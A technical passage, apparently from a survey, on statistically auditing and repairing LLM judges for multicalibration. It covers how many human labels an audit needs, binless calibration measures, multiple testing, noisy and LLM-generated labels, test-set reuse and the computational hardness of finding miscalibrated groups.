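Suppose a judge gives an extra point to any answer with headings, and the alterations add headings to one answer at a time, so Δ = 1. With δ = 0.01, the unshrunk scores can't satisfy the condition for any τ below 14. To reach τ = 0.5, the auditor has to shrink every difference between scores to less than 3.5% of its original size. If a = 0.02, a one-point difference becomes 0.02. For a batch of 500 cases, the formula then allows noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.006 per score.

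This noise makes close comparisons less reliable, and the guarantee doesn't require it. The theorem sets only a maximum for the noise, so adding less gives the same guarantee with more accurate scores. The guarantee comes from shrinking the scores, which doesn't change their order. In the example, an answer with headings still has a 0.02 advantage over an equally good answer without them, and the noise will rarely reverse it. Best-of-N sampling would therefore favor headings almost as much as before.

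Feuer and colleagues tested the method with four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the new scores correlated 61 to 99% with the original rankings, and most combinations of judge and bias exceeded 80%. These correlations measure how much of the judge's original ranking survives, including any bias in it, but not how well the ranking agrees with people.

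The guarantee holds only for the fixed batch and the chosen kind of alteration, and for unknown biases whose measured effect would be no larger. Feuer and colleagues make no claim about accuracy, and a judge that gives every answer the same score would satisfy the guarantee whatever people think of the answers. Conversely, multicalibration doesn't stop a judge from changing its verdict when someone adds headings. To guarantee agreement with people, Feuer and colleagues suggest combining their method with conformal prediction, which uses labeled cases to put an interval around each score.

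## How many human labels an audit needs

Testing a fixed evaluator on a list of groups can take far fewer human labels than learning a new one that is right on every group.

### Testing a fixed evaluator

Suppose an auditor wants to check a judge on 1,000 groups and ten confidence bands, or 10,000 combinations. For each combination, the auditor takes n random cases with human labels and averages

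Z = g(x) · 1{f(x) in the band} · (Y − f(x)).

Z always lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of sample averages, then gives

Pr[the average is off by more than t] ≤ 2 · exp(−nt²/2).

The chance that at least one of K averages is off by more than t is at most K times as large. Setting this chance to δ and solving for n gives

n = 2 · ln(2K/δ) / t².

With K = 10,000, t = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 12.9 and n is about 64,500. The number of groups affects n much less than the accuracy t does. Increasing the number of groups from 1,000 to a million would raise n to 99,000, while halving t to 0.01 would raise it to 258,000.

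This budget treats each band separately, but multicalibration adds up the absolute errors of a group's bands, and ten errors of 0.02 add up to 0.2. The auditor can estimate this total directly instead of making each band's estimate ten times as accurate. A sum of absolute values is the largest total one can get by choosing a plus or minus sign for each term, so the auditor can apply Hoeffding's inequality to all 1,000 × 2^10 signed sums, an argument that *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) also uses. About 84,200 labels are then enough to estimate every group's total error within 0.02.

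Both budgets are pessimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a Z that jumps between −1 and 1, whereas Z is 0 for every case outside the combination. Bernstein's inequality takes this into account through the variance s²:

Pr[the average is off by more than t] ≤ 2 · exp(−nt² / (2s² + 2ct/3)),

where c is the farthest that Z can be from its mean. If each band holds a tenth of the cases and the judge's Brier score is at most 0.25 in every band, s² is at most 0.025 and c at most 1.1. The 10,000 separate estimates then need only about 2,100 labels. The signed sums use all of a group's cases and have a larger variance, so they need about 22,000.

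### What a rare group costs

None of these budgets gives a useful guarantee for a group with 1% of the cases. Its joint error can't exceed 0.01, so it always meets a limit of 0.02, however large its average residual is. To estimate that average within 0.1, the auditor must estimate the joint error within 0.001. With t = 0.001 and 1,000 whole groups, Hoeffding's formula gives 21 million labels.

The auditor needs far fewer labels when averaging only over cases inside the group. With t = 0.1, the same formula gives 2,100 labels from the group, or about 212,000 labels if the auditor samples cases at random.

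Checking each band of the group takes more labels in total. Within a band of width 0.1, residuals span a range of 1.1 instead of 2, which lowers the requirement to 780 labels per band, even with all 10,000 combinations to check. Ten equally common bands need 7,800 labels from the group, or 780,000 labels drawn at random. If the top band holds only 1% of the group, filling that band alone takes 7.8 million random labels.

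A normal approximation is less strict than Hoeffding's inequality and reasonable for averages over this many labels. For a judge that outputs 0.7, it requires about 80 labels for a single combination chosen in advance, or about 440 per combination if the audit covers 10,000. An auditor who over-samples 20 rare languages could collect 4,400 labels in each language, 440 for each of ten bands, for a total of 88,000.

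### Measuring the error without bins

Binned estimates of calibration error are biased upward because taking absolute values counts random differences as error. Suppose a judge is perfectly calibrated on a group, and the auditor has 500 labels spread evenly over ten bands. The binned ECE will average about 0.045, although the true error is zero. With 100 bands, it will average about 0.14. Wider bands reduce this bias but hide errors that cancel within a band.

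Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, avoid the choice of bands with the Kuiper statistic, the measure based on running totals that the CaLLM experiments also used. For a group of n cases sorted by the evaluator's output, the running total is

C_j = (1/n) · Σ (Yᵢ − f(xᵢ)), summed over the first j cases,

starting from C₀ = 0. The statistic D, the highest value of C_j minus the lowest, equals the largest total residual, in absolute value, over any interval of outputs, divided by n.

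For the earlier judge that scores Swahili answers 0.5 or 0.9 at random, the running total rises to 0.1 over the answers scored 0.5, then falls back to zero over those scored 0.9, so D is 0.1. But D can be small even when errors are large, if they alternate in sign. If a judge's scores are alternately 0.2 too low and 0.2 too high across ten equal bands, the ECE is 0.2 and D is only 0.02.

D has a noise level too, which depends on the group's size. For an evaluator that is exactly right, the standard deviation of the final running total is

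σ = √(Σ f(xᵢ)(1 − f(xᵢ))) / n,

and D is at most about 1.6σ on average. With outputs of 0.7, that is 0.07 for a group of 100 cases and 0.007 for a group of 10,000. The largest D among many groups therefore tends to come from a tiny group. Guy and colleagues divide each group's D by its σ before taking the maximum, then multiply by the σ of the whole population to return to the original scale.

They tested this on census data from California, predicting which of 134,094 households had a tablet computer. They reserved a quarter of the households for testing and generated 1,000 groups by randomly splitting on features such as county and number of vehicles. Isotonic regression lowered D for the whole population from 0.057 to 0.004, about what noise alone would produce. The scaled maximum over groups fell from 0.057 to 0.017, still about six times the noise level. Without the scaling, the maximum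 rose from 0.41 to 0.53, so the correction appeared to have done harm.

As in the CaLLM results, the scaling understates errors in rare groups, so an error of 0.2 on a group with 1% of the cases counts as only about 0.02. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that large errors in small groups can go unnoticed while the whole population is poorly calibrated. The scaled maximum helps find the group with the strongest evidence of error, but an auditor who wants to know the size of that error should also report the group's unscaled D with its noise level.

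### Which groups to flag

If an audit tests 1,000 groups at a 5% significance level, the judge will look wrong on about 50 of them by chance, even if it is right on all of them. Requiring a p-value below 0.00005 for each group keeps the chance of any false flag below 5%, but it misses many real errors.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* uses a less strict rule, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The auditor uses the bootstrap to compute a p-value for each group, where a smaller p-value is stronger evidence that the group's error exceeds a tolerance. The auditor then finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/1,000, and flags the k groups with the smallest p-values. If k is 20, the cutoff is 0.001, which is 20 times the stricter rule's 0.00005. With enough data, at most 5% of flagged groups are false alarms on average. For yes-or-no labels, this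 holds even when the groups overlap.

The test used for each group also affects how many real violations an audit detects. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combined several tests with the same procedure in simulations with 1,000 cases. One of its own tests detected more real violations than the ordinary t-test, especially with skewed data. Residuals are skewed when a judge outputs probabilities close to 0 or 1.

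This procedure is suitable for choosing which groups to patch. It can't certify unflagged groups, because a group with five labels will rarely be flagged, however wrong the judge is. Certification requires an upper limit on every group's error, which the budgets above provide.

### Errors that no finite sample can reveal

Some measures of calibration, such as the ECE of an evaluator whose outputs never repeat, are impossible to test however many labels the auditor collects. Suppose a judge's outputs are all close to 0.5. In one population, every answer has a 50% chance of being labeled acceptable. In another, each possible output has a fixed label, which is acceptable for a random half of them and unacceptable for the rest. The true ECE is near zero in the first population and near 0.5 in the second. But as long as no output repeats in the sample, the auditor can't tell the two populations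 apart, because the labels look like coin tosses in both.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, study this problem for a measure based on decisions. Suppose a user accepts answers or rejects them according to the judge's output. The calibration decision loss is the most that any such user could gain by first remapping the outputs, for example by treating 0.8 as 0.6. It is zero if the judge is perfectly calibrated. Whether an auditor can test it depends on which remappings the user may choose:

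| Measure | Testable with finitely many labels? |
|---|---|
| ECE, without rounding the outputs | No |
| Largest total residual over an interval of outputs | Yes |
| Largest average residual under weights that change gradually with the output | Yes |
| Decision loss, any remapping | No |
| Decision loss, gradual remappings | No |
| Decision loss, increasing remappings | Yes |

Gradual remappings are untestable, even though gradual weights are testable, because a user may accept every answer above a threshold such as 0.5. A remapping can move outputs just above or just below 0.5, so even a very gradual one can pick out any finite set of outputs. The measure becomes testable if small changes in the output also have only small effects on the user's loss.

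In the general result, the number of labels needed depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of outputs that the allowed remappings, followed by a threshold, can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Up to logarithmic factors, on the order of d/ε² labels are enough to test the decision loss within ε, and at least on the order of √d are necessary. The dimension d is 1 for increasing remappings and infinite for gradual ones.

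The Kuiper statistic estimates the second measure in the table, the largest total residual over an interval. For losses between 0 and 1, the decision loss for increasing remappings is at most twice this residual. If an auditor establishes that the residual is at most 0.02 on a group, no increasing correction, including isotonic regression, can improve a user's average result there by more than 0.04.

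Rounding the judge's outputs to ten values makes the ECE testable, but the result applies only to the rounded judge. A developer who wants the guarantee has to use the rounded outputs, which create ties in best-of-N sampling.

### Learning a multicalibrated evaluator

Learning an evaluator with good marginal calibration takes only on the order of 1/ε² labels, because it can output the overall share of 1s on every case, and that share is all that has to be estimated within ε. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that multicalibration takes on the order of 1/ε³ labels, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups can grow with 1/ε. Here ε is the worst group's joint error, summed over all output values. Halving this error takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for marginal calibration.

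Proven guarantees used to be much weaker. In the same terms, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues was guaranteed to work with on the order of 1/ε⁷ labels, and later ones with 1/ε⁴. These figures are upper limits from proofs, so the older algorithms may need fewer labels.

The third power comes from a tradeoff between two errors. If an evaluator has K possible outputs, rounding to these outputs causes an error of up to 1/(2K), and estimating the residuals at each output from n labels causes a random error of about √(K/n). More outputs reduce the rounding error but leave fewer labels for each. The best K is about n^(1/3), which makes both errors about n^(−1/3).

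To prove that no method can do better, the paper constructs a difficult population. Imagine m equally common kinds of prompts, with m slightly smaller than 1/ε. The share of acceptable answers rises from each kind to the next like a staircase, except that every second step is either flat or slightly higher, depending on a hidden bit. The height of these small steps is on the order of 1/m. The proof then has three parts:

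1. The group class is small, but weighted sums of its groups approximate every rule of the form "all kinds before this step". Because the shares only rise, any given output is too high for the kinds before some step and too low for those after it. The groups can therefore detect errors that would otherwise cancel, so a multicalibrated evaluator must be close to the true shares.
2. An evaluator this accurate reveals the hidden bits. The paper uses only patterns of bits that differ from one another in many places, so a few errors don't matter.
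3. Distinguishing shares that differ by 1/m takes about m² labels for each kind of prompt. With m kinds, that is m³.

With 50 kinds, for example, this means roughly 2,500 labels for each and 125,000 in total.

This lower bound describes how the number of labels grows in the worst case as ε shrinks. It also divides by the cube of ln(1/ε), which is about 60 for ε = 0.02. Ignoring constants, the bound is then 2,100 labels, slightly less than the 2,500 from 1/ε². It exceeds 1/ε² only when ε is below about 0.01. An auditor repairing an already decent judge with a tolerance of 0.05 therefore can't infer from this theorem that the repair will take 8,000 labels, or any other particular number.

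The number of labels also depends on the group class. With a small, fixed number of groups, it need not grow as 1/ε³. Five groups divide all cases into at most 32 cells, according to which groups each case belongs to, and the evaluator can output the average label in each cell. For G groups, this takes on the order of 2^G/ε² labels. With ε = 0.02, that is about 80,000 labels for five groups and 2.6 million for ten, compared with 125,000 from 1/ε³. The resulting evaluator gives every answer in a cell the same score, so it may be much less useful than the judge it replaces.

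For larger classes, the proven upper limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Whether this growth is necessary is an open question.

The algorithm that achieves 1/ε³ produces a randomized evaluator. It goes through the labeled cases one at a time and updates its prediction rule after each. The final evaluator picks one of these rules at random whenever it scores a case, so the same answer might get 0.7 once and 0.8 the next time. The lower bound also covers randomized evaluators, so randomness can't reduce the number of labels any further. Nobody knows whether a deterministic evaluator can do as well with the same number of labels. One idea is to pick a rule at random once for each possible case and always use that rule for that case. This should work if no single case is common, because errors on different cases then average out. Free text mostly meets this condition,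 but a benchmark that reuses the same few hundred prompts and answers may not.

Dwork and colleagues showed that on the order of log(number of distinguishers)/ε⁴ labels, up to another logarithmic factor, are enough to learn an evaluator that satisfies outcome indistinguishability when the distinguishers see only the case and the label. Hu and colleagues extended this to infinite families of distinguishers by replacing the logarithm with the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension for functions with values between 0 and 1.

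Prior knowledge can reduce the number of labels needed much further. Hu and colleagues give an example in which the learner already knows the true probabilities on half of the cases. Learning takes no labels if the distinguishers examine only that half, but if they can examine anything in the other half, the learner must find nearly every true probability there. Two families of distinguishers that look equally complex can therefore need very different numbers of labels.

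### Several scores at once

*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluators that predict several related quantities, such as the mean, variance and skewness of the grades people would give an answer. The variance can't be multicalibrated alone, but it can be together with the mean. Lu and colleagues extend this to k quantities, each defined relative to the previous ones, and prove that the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε^(k+2), up to logarithmic factors.

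The cause is again the number of bands. The auditor has to compare cases that agree on all k predictions, so the bands become cells of a k-dimensional grid. With a spacing of ε, there are about 1/ε^k cells, and the labels have to control the sum of the errors in all of them. The same exponent applies to averages of several separate scores, with d scores requiring 1/ε^(d+2), a result that Lu and colleagues credit to Collina and colleagues. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the growth looks like this:

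| Error ε | Marginal calibration | Multicalibration, one score | Two scores | Three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 6.25 million | 312.5 million |

A developer with a three-part rubric for accuracy, completeness and style will rarely be able to collect as many labels as the last column requires. Multicalibrating each score separately would take at most three times as many labels as multicalibrating one. But then, among answers predicted to score 0.8 for accuracy, errors on those with high predicted style could cancel errors on those with low predicted style.

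### Noisy labels

Human labels can also be wrong, for instance because raters misread an answer or click the wrong button. Such errors differ from honest disagreement, which is part of what the evaluator should predict. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped at random. Where the true share of 1s is 0.9, the observed share is 0.82, so an evaluator that correctly outputs 0.9 appears overconfident by 0.08, and patching it to match the labels would make it less accurate.

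If the auditor knows the flip rate η, the correction is

true share = (observed share − η) / (1 − 2η).

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that correcting a binned calibration error requires only the average noise rate in each bin, which is much easier to estimate than which labels are wrong. But the correction divides by 1 − 2η, where η is the flip rate, and this also magnifies the random error. At a flip rate of 10%, the auditor needs about 56% more labels for the same accuracy. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* finds that, with such corrections, the estimation error still falls with the square root of the number of labels when the auditor knows how the noise arises.

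The noise rate may differ between groups. If raters flip 20% of labels on Swahili answers but the auditor assumes 10%, the auditor observes a share of 0.74 where the true share is 0.9, and corrects it only to 0.8. The auditor then reports an error of 0.1 that doesn't exist. Having several people label a sample of cases in each group would help estimate each group's noise rate.

*LWCal* (2026) gives less weight to labels that contradict the model's own score. This improved calibration on nine tabular tasks with moderate noise. But it would be risky in an audit, because labels that contradict the judge are also the evidence that the judge is wrong.

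### Labels from another LLM

Labels from a second LLM are cheap, but using them as if they were human measures agreement between two models. Prediction-powered inference uses a smaller number of human labels to correct them. For one group, let Ŷ be the LLM's label. The estimate is

average residual = (average of Ŷ − f over many cases) − (average of Ŷ − Y over m cases with human labels).

The second average measures the LLM's bias on the group. Subtracting it makes the estimate correct on average, even if the LLM is a poor labeler. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that more LLM labels reduce the variance without adding bias.

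An auditor can use a variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) to calculate how many human labels this saves. Suppose people accept 70% of the answers in a group, all of which the judge scores 0.7. With m human labels alone, the variance of the estimate is 0.21/m. If the LLM agrees with people on 90% of these answers, and wrongly accepts answers as often as it wrongly rejects them, unlimited LLM labels reduce the variance to 0.1/m, so the auditor needs about half as many human labels. If it agrees on only 80%, the variance is 0.2/m and the saving falls to about 5%.

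The human labels must come from the group being audited. If the LLM overrates long answers by ten points and underrates short ones by ten, its overall bias is zero, so a single overall correction changes nothing. A judge with the same two errors would then pass the audit on both groups.

Shared bias of this kind occurs in practice. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length bias on Nectar, a dataset with seven answers per prompt ranked by GPT-4, whose rankings also favor detail. The judge recovered 58% of the top two answers before the correction and 52% after it. That decline doesn't show whether people would have found the corrected judge worse.

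The LLM's errors also depend on its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples in a judge's prompt. On NExT-QA, a video question set, mostly "yes" examples raised the judge's acceptance rate to 29.5 points above human consensus, while mostly "no" examples left it close to consensus. An auditor who changes the labeling prompt or the model therefore has to measure the bias again with human labels.

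### Using the same test set for successive audits

Developers often audit a judge, repair it and audit the new version on the same test set, even though the earlier results influenced the repair. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) started a line of research on this problem. One solution is to limit how much information each audit reveals.

If the auditor reports only "pass" or "fail", and the developer's changes depend on the test labels only through these reports, ten successive audits can involve at most 1,023 different judges. The auditor can cover all of them in advance by multiplying the number of combinations in the first calculation by 1,023. This raises the number of labels needed from 64,500 to about 99,000 for all ten audits.

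If the auditor also names the worst combination of group and band and the direction of its error after each failed audit, there are about 20,000 possible reports, and the number of labels needed rises to about 510,000. Using fresh labels for every audit would take about 760,000 for the same 95% confidence over all ten. Reusing the test set takes fewer labels even with detailed reports, but it saves many more when the auditor reveals little. The developer can use a separate set of labels to find the groups to patch.

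Another solution is to add random noise to the reports, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues do during repair. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) uses differential privacy, a formal limit on the influence of any single labeled case. Each audit weakens this limit by an amount that auditors can calculate in advance, so they know when the test set is used up and they need new labels. The calculation covers only what the reports reveal, so it no longer applies if the developer reads the test cases and their labels directly.

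## Computational limits of searching for violated groups

The computing time of a simple search for violated groups grows in proportion to the number of groups, although the number of labels an audit needs grows only with the logarithm of that number. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues bound the running time of the patching algorithm by the product of the number of groups, the time it takes to decide whether a case belongs to a group, and a factor that depends on the tolerance and the smallest group's mass. With enough groups, an auditor can collect the labels needed and still be unable to finish the search.

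Suppose 100 yes-or-no attributes describe each case. The label counts below come from Hoeffding's inequality, for estimating the joint error on every whole group within 0.02 with 95% confidence:

| Groups | Number of groups | Labels | Time at a million groups per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix at most four attributes | 64 million | 108,000 | About a minute |
| Fix any number of attributes | 5 × 10^47 | 568,000 | About 10^34 years |

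Short English descriptions of groups are just as hard to list. A thousand common words make 10^30 strings of ten words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to check. A language model would have to read every labeled case to apply each description. The number of possible circuits also grows exponentially with their size.

Some large classes are still easy to search. For example, if the class contains the groups "answers longer than w words" for every w, the auditor can sort the labeled answers by length, then find the cutoff with the largest joint error in one pass by keeping a running total of the residuals.

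### Finding a group is a learning problem

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues analyze this search using weak agnostic learning. Let y be a noisy label between −1 and 1, and let c be a rule that outputs 1 for cases in a group and −1 for all others. The correlation between them is E[c(x) · y]. If some rule in the class has a correlation above ρ with the labels, a weak agnostic learner with parameters ρ and τ, where τ ≤ ρ, returns a rule h with a correlation above τ, with high probability.

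The learner is "agnostic" because the labels don't have to follow any rule in the class, and "weak" because τ can be much smaller than ρ. The rule h can come from outside the class and output any number between −1 and 1.

To search for a violated group, the auditor gives the learner the evaluator's residuals as labels. They take one confidence band at a time, set y = Y − f(x) for cases in the band, and set y = 0 for all others. They first shift the band's outputs, if necessary, so that the average residual over the whole band is zero. The residuals inside and outside a group then cancel, so

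E[c(x) · y] = 2 × (mass of the group within the band) × (average residual there).

A violated group is therefore a rule that correlates with the residuals. In the earlier example, the judge gave 4,000 answers a score of 0.9, but the 500 in Swahili deserved 0.7. The rule "in Swahili" has a correlation of 2 × 0.125 × (−0.2) = −0.05 with the residuals in that band. To find negative correlations like this one, the auditor runs the learner again with all signs reversed.

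The rule h may not correspond to any group, but the auditor can still use it for repair by adding τ · h(x) to the outputs in the band. This lowers the Brier score by at least

2τ · E[h(x) · y] − τ² · E[h(x)²] ≥ τ².

This limits the number of corrections, as with ordinary patches. Once the learner stops returning rules with correlation above τ, the auditor can conclude that no group in the class has a correlation above ρ.

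The learner has to detect very weak patterns. The theorem requires ρ to be at most α²λγ/2, where α is the tolerance, λ is the width of the bands and γ is the mass of the smallest group. With α = λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, ρ can be at most 0.000005.

### Why no repair method can avoid the problem

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, that any algorithm that achieves multicalibration can serve as a weak agnostic learner. Someone who wants a rule that correlates with labels of 1 and −1 can run the multicalibration algorithm to predict the average label, on a scale from −1 to 1, and use the sign of its output.

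For example, suppose a hidden group contains half of all cases, and the labels agree with its rule 60% of the time. The average label is then 0.2 inside the group and −0.2 outside. A predictor that outputs 0 everywhere is calibrated overall but wrong by 0.2 on the group. A perfectly multicalibrated predictor must average 0.2 on the group, so its outputs there are at least 0.2 from zero on average. It is also calibrated over all cases, so the labels average v wherever it outputs v. The correlation between the sign of its output and the labels therefore equals the average distance of its outputs from zero, which is at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 over all cases. The hidden rule's correlation with the labels is 0.2.

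With approximate multicalibration, the theorem guarantees any τ up to the smaller of ρ − 2γ and ρ/4 − 4α. For ρ = 0.2, γ = 0.05 and α = 0.005, this limit is 0.03. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors. A new repair method might be faster in practice, but it can't be efficient for every pattern of labels unless the class has an efficient learner.

### Classes that are hard to search

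Many classes probably have no such learner. Under standard assumptions, cryptographers can build small circuits with secret keys whose outputs look like coin tosses to any efficient algorithm that doesn't have the key. With 128-bit keys, there are 2^128 such circuits, and each defines a group. If people's labels matched one of these circuits, a judge that output 0.5 for every case would be miscalibrated on that circuit's group, but no efficient search could find the group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under such assumptions, the time needed for multicalibration must in general grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

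This also applies to short descriptions in English if a program is allowed to carry them out, because one sentence can name a standard keyed function and state a key. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) point out in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that an auditor for a larger class is also an auditor for every class inside it. So a search that covered all short descriptions would also have to cover the keyed functions.

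Even for linear rules, the search is hard in the worst case. A linear rule multiplies each feature of a case by a weight, adds the results and accepts the case if the total exceeds a threshold. Auditors might apply such rules to text embeddings. If a linear rule fits all the labels exactly, linear programming finds it quickly. The search becomes hard when the labels depart from the rule in arbitrary ways. Gopalan and colleagues use a 2016 result by Daniely that no polynomial-time algorithm can then be sure of finding a rule that correlates even slightly with the labels, including when some linear rule has a correlation close to 1.

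Daniely's result assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell a random collection of parity constraints from one in which most of the constraints can hold at once. A parity constraint states whether the number of 1s among a few chosen variables is odd or even.

These results all concern the worst case. People don't use a secret key to judge answers, and ordinary regression often finds linear patterns in real data. The results rule out an efficient search guaranteed to work for every pattern of human judgments, but the errors of a particular LLM judge may still be easy to find.

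### Evaluators that predict one of many labels

Some evaluators predict more than a yes or no, such as which of 20 responses people would consider best. An auditor can define a great many tests on the 20 predicted probabilities, even without using the text. For example, a user may want to know how likely it is that the best response is in a particular subset of the 20, and there are about a million subsets.

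Let k be the number of possible labels, v the list of predicted probabilities, and Yⱼ a variable that is 1 if the label is j and 0 otherwise. Gopalan and colleagues measure

|E[Σⱼ wⱼ(v) · (Yⱼ − vⱼ)]|

for the worst choice of weight functions wⱼ from a class. They prove that finding weights with a large error is equivalent to weak agnostic learning with ordinary yes-or-no labels.

The obvious way to turn a learner into an auditor is to check one label at a time. But an error of α may be spread over all k labels, so the learner might have to detect a correlation of α/k. Gopalan and colleagues avoid this loss by mixing real and simulated labels:

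1. For each case, toss a coin. On heads, keep the real label. On tails, replace it with a label drawn from the evaluator's probabilities.
2. Sort the cases by label into k piles.
3. In each pile, have the learner predict from the evaluator's output which labels are real.

For every k, if the error exceeds α, then in at least one pile that is large enough to use, some weight function in the class has a correlation above α/3 with the answer. So the auditor is looking for a distinguisher, as in outcome indistinguishability.

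An auditor can be turned into a learner by giving it artificial predictions and labels. The first label occurs slightly more often than predicted where y is positive and slightly less often where y is negative, and the second label does the opposite. An auditor that detects this miscalibration has therefore learned something about y. The auditor's class may have to differ slightly from the learner's, but for linear rules the two are the same.

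The equivalence lets Gopalan and colleagues sort tests into easy and hard ones. All of the tests below first compute a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities:

| How the weight depends on the sum | Time to find an error of α |
|---|---|
| Jumps at a threshold | Not polynomial in k, if the puzzle above is hard |
| Changes gradually | k^O(1/α) |
| Follows an S-shaped curve | k^O(log(1/α)) |

Thresholds matter because they describe users who choose between two actions. An earlier paper defined calibration for these users and showed that it requires a number of labels polynomial in k. Gopalan and colleagues show that the computing time is not polynomial in k, even for errors close to 1/3.

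For gradual weights, the method scores each new prediction by adding up the residuals of the labeled cases, weighted by how similar their predictions are to the new one. With n labeled cases, this takes about n² comparisons and no training. But the number of steps grows as k^(1/α), ignoring constants. With k = 20 labels and an error of α = 0.1, that is 20^10, or about 10^13 steps, compared with about 1,000 for S-shaped weights. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm for gradual weights can run in time polynomial in both k and 1/α.

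### Tests that use the evaluator's own answers

Finding a violation can be hard even when the evaluator is cheap to run. With query access, the reverse can happen: the tests are cheap, but any evaluator that passes them must be expensive to run. Dwork and colleagues prove this with labels based on cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all connected to each other. Counting cliques quickly gets harder as their size i increases. But each clique of size i that contains a point p consists of p and a clique of size i − 1 among p's neighbors, so

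i × (cliques of size i) = Σₚ (cliques of size i − 1 among the neighbors of p).

Someone who can ask for the counts at size i − 1 needs only one query per point to find the count at size i.

In the construction, each case consists of a network and a yes-or-no question about how many cliques of a certain size it contains. There is one distinguisher per size. The one for the smallest size computes the answer itself. Each of the others queries the evaluator about cliques with one fewer point and uses the replies to check the label, correcting for wrong replies if they are rare enough. An evaluator that passes all the tests must therefore be right on nearly all questions about the smallest size, then the next, and so on up to the largest.

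For networks of 1,000 points and cliques of up to 12 points, each of the 12 distinguishers takes roughly 1,000³, or a billion, steps. The fastest known way to count cliques of 12 points takes about 10^28 steps. If no much faster method exists, an evaluator needs roughly 10^28 steps or more to pass with a tolerance of 1/1,200.

A second proof needs only a milder assumption, BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problems solvable with polynomial memory cannot be solved in polynomial time, even with random choices. Under this assumption, a polynomial number of fast distinguishers is enough to defeat every polynomial-time evaluator. However, the proof uses labels that are themselves too hard to compute in polynomial time, and the tolerance shrinks as the cases get longer. Both bounds also hold for auditors who have the evaluator's code, because they can run it to answer their own queries.

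These results limit how fast an evaluator that passes the tests can run, not how fast an auditor can search, since 12 distinguishers are easy to check one by one. They also support the earlier argument by Dwork and colleagues that auditors need query access. With the same computing budget, an auditor who can query the evaluator can run much stronger tests, because the evaluator does part of the computation. An auditor could try something similar with a judge of mathematical proofs by querying it about each step and comparing its outputs with people's verdicts on whole proofs.

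### When a search finds nothing

Auditors often search rich classes with methods that are not guaranteed to find a violated group, such as training a neural network to predict the residuals or asking an LLM to read the evaluator's mistakes and describe what they have in common. If the search finds a group, new labels can confirm the error regardless of how the group was found. But if it finds nothing, that result applies only to that method with its particular settings and data, and the class may still contain violated groups.

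A greedy search can miss a violated group defined by only two attributes. In an earlier example, the judge output 0.7 for every answer, although the correct value was 0.9 for long answers with code and short answers without code, and 0.5 for the others. A greedy decision tree splits the cases on one attribute at a time. Splitting on length alone gives an average residual of zero on both sides, and so does splitting on code alone. A tree that requires every split to improve the fit therefore stops before its first split, although splitting on both attributes would reveal an error of 0.2 in every cell.

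The same pattern with more attributes defeats a much wider range of methods. Suppose a judge overrates answers that have an odd number of ten specific attributes and underrates the rest. If all combinations of attributes are equally common, the average residual is zero on every group whose definition omits at least one of the ten. With 100 attributes to choose from, there are 17 trillion sets of ten. Many learning methods, including gradient descent, can work using only approximate averages over the data. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, call these statistical query algorithms and name odd-or-even rules as the most notable example of what they can't learn. Human judgments probably don't follow a rule with ten such attributes, but an auditor can't rule out rules with fewer attributes without checking.

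Auditors can measure which errors a search can find by planting some. They pick a group where the evaluator seems to be right, lower its outputs there by 0.1, and run the search. If the search finds 95 of 100 errors planted in combinations of language and topic, finding nothing in the real outputs is good evidence against errors of that kind and size, but weak evidence about other kinds.

An LLM can also supply a short list of groups to test. If it proposes 1,000 descriptions, the auditor can test all of them on new labels and get a full guarantee for those groups, but none for descriptions the LLM didn't propose.

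### Proving the result to an outsider

Suppose a developer has used many human labels to repair a judge, and a customer with fewer labels wants to know whether the result is valid. Ngo and Kim construct certificates for this kind of situation. Their theorem covers every statistical query algorithm that makes no random choices. The patching algorithm qualifies in the form that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues analyze, because it uses the labels only through approximate averages. The procedure would be:

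1. The developer runs the algorithm and publishes the repaired judge with a record of every average it asked for and every answer.
2. The customer runs the same algorithm, takes the answers from the record, and checks that the result is the published judge.
3. The customer estimates all the recorded averages from their own labeled cases and rejects the judge if any answer is too far off.

The customer needs fewer labels because the complete list of averages is fixed before they look at their data, whereas the developer chose each average after seeing earlier answers. For k averages and tolerance τ, the developer needs on the order of √k/τ² labels, and the customer needs on the order of log(k)/τ². With a million averages and a tolerance of 0.02, the developer needs about 2.5 million labels and the customer about 35,000, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors.

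If the customer accepts, then with high probability the judge is multicalibrated on the customer's own distribution of cases, even if the developer cheated or used different prompts. If the customer rejects, the customer can't tell which of the two happened.

The certificate requires fewer labels than repeating the repair, but not necessarily fewer than a direct audit. Because the published judge is fixed, the customer could ignore the record and test the judge on a list of groups. By the same rough formula, checking 10,000 combinations of group and band would take about 23,000 labels.

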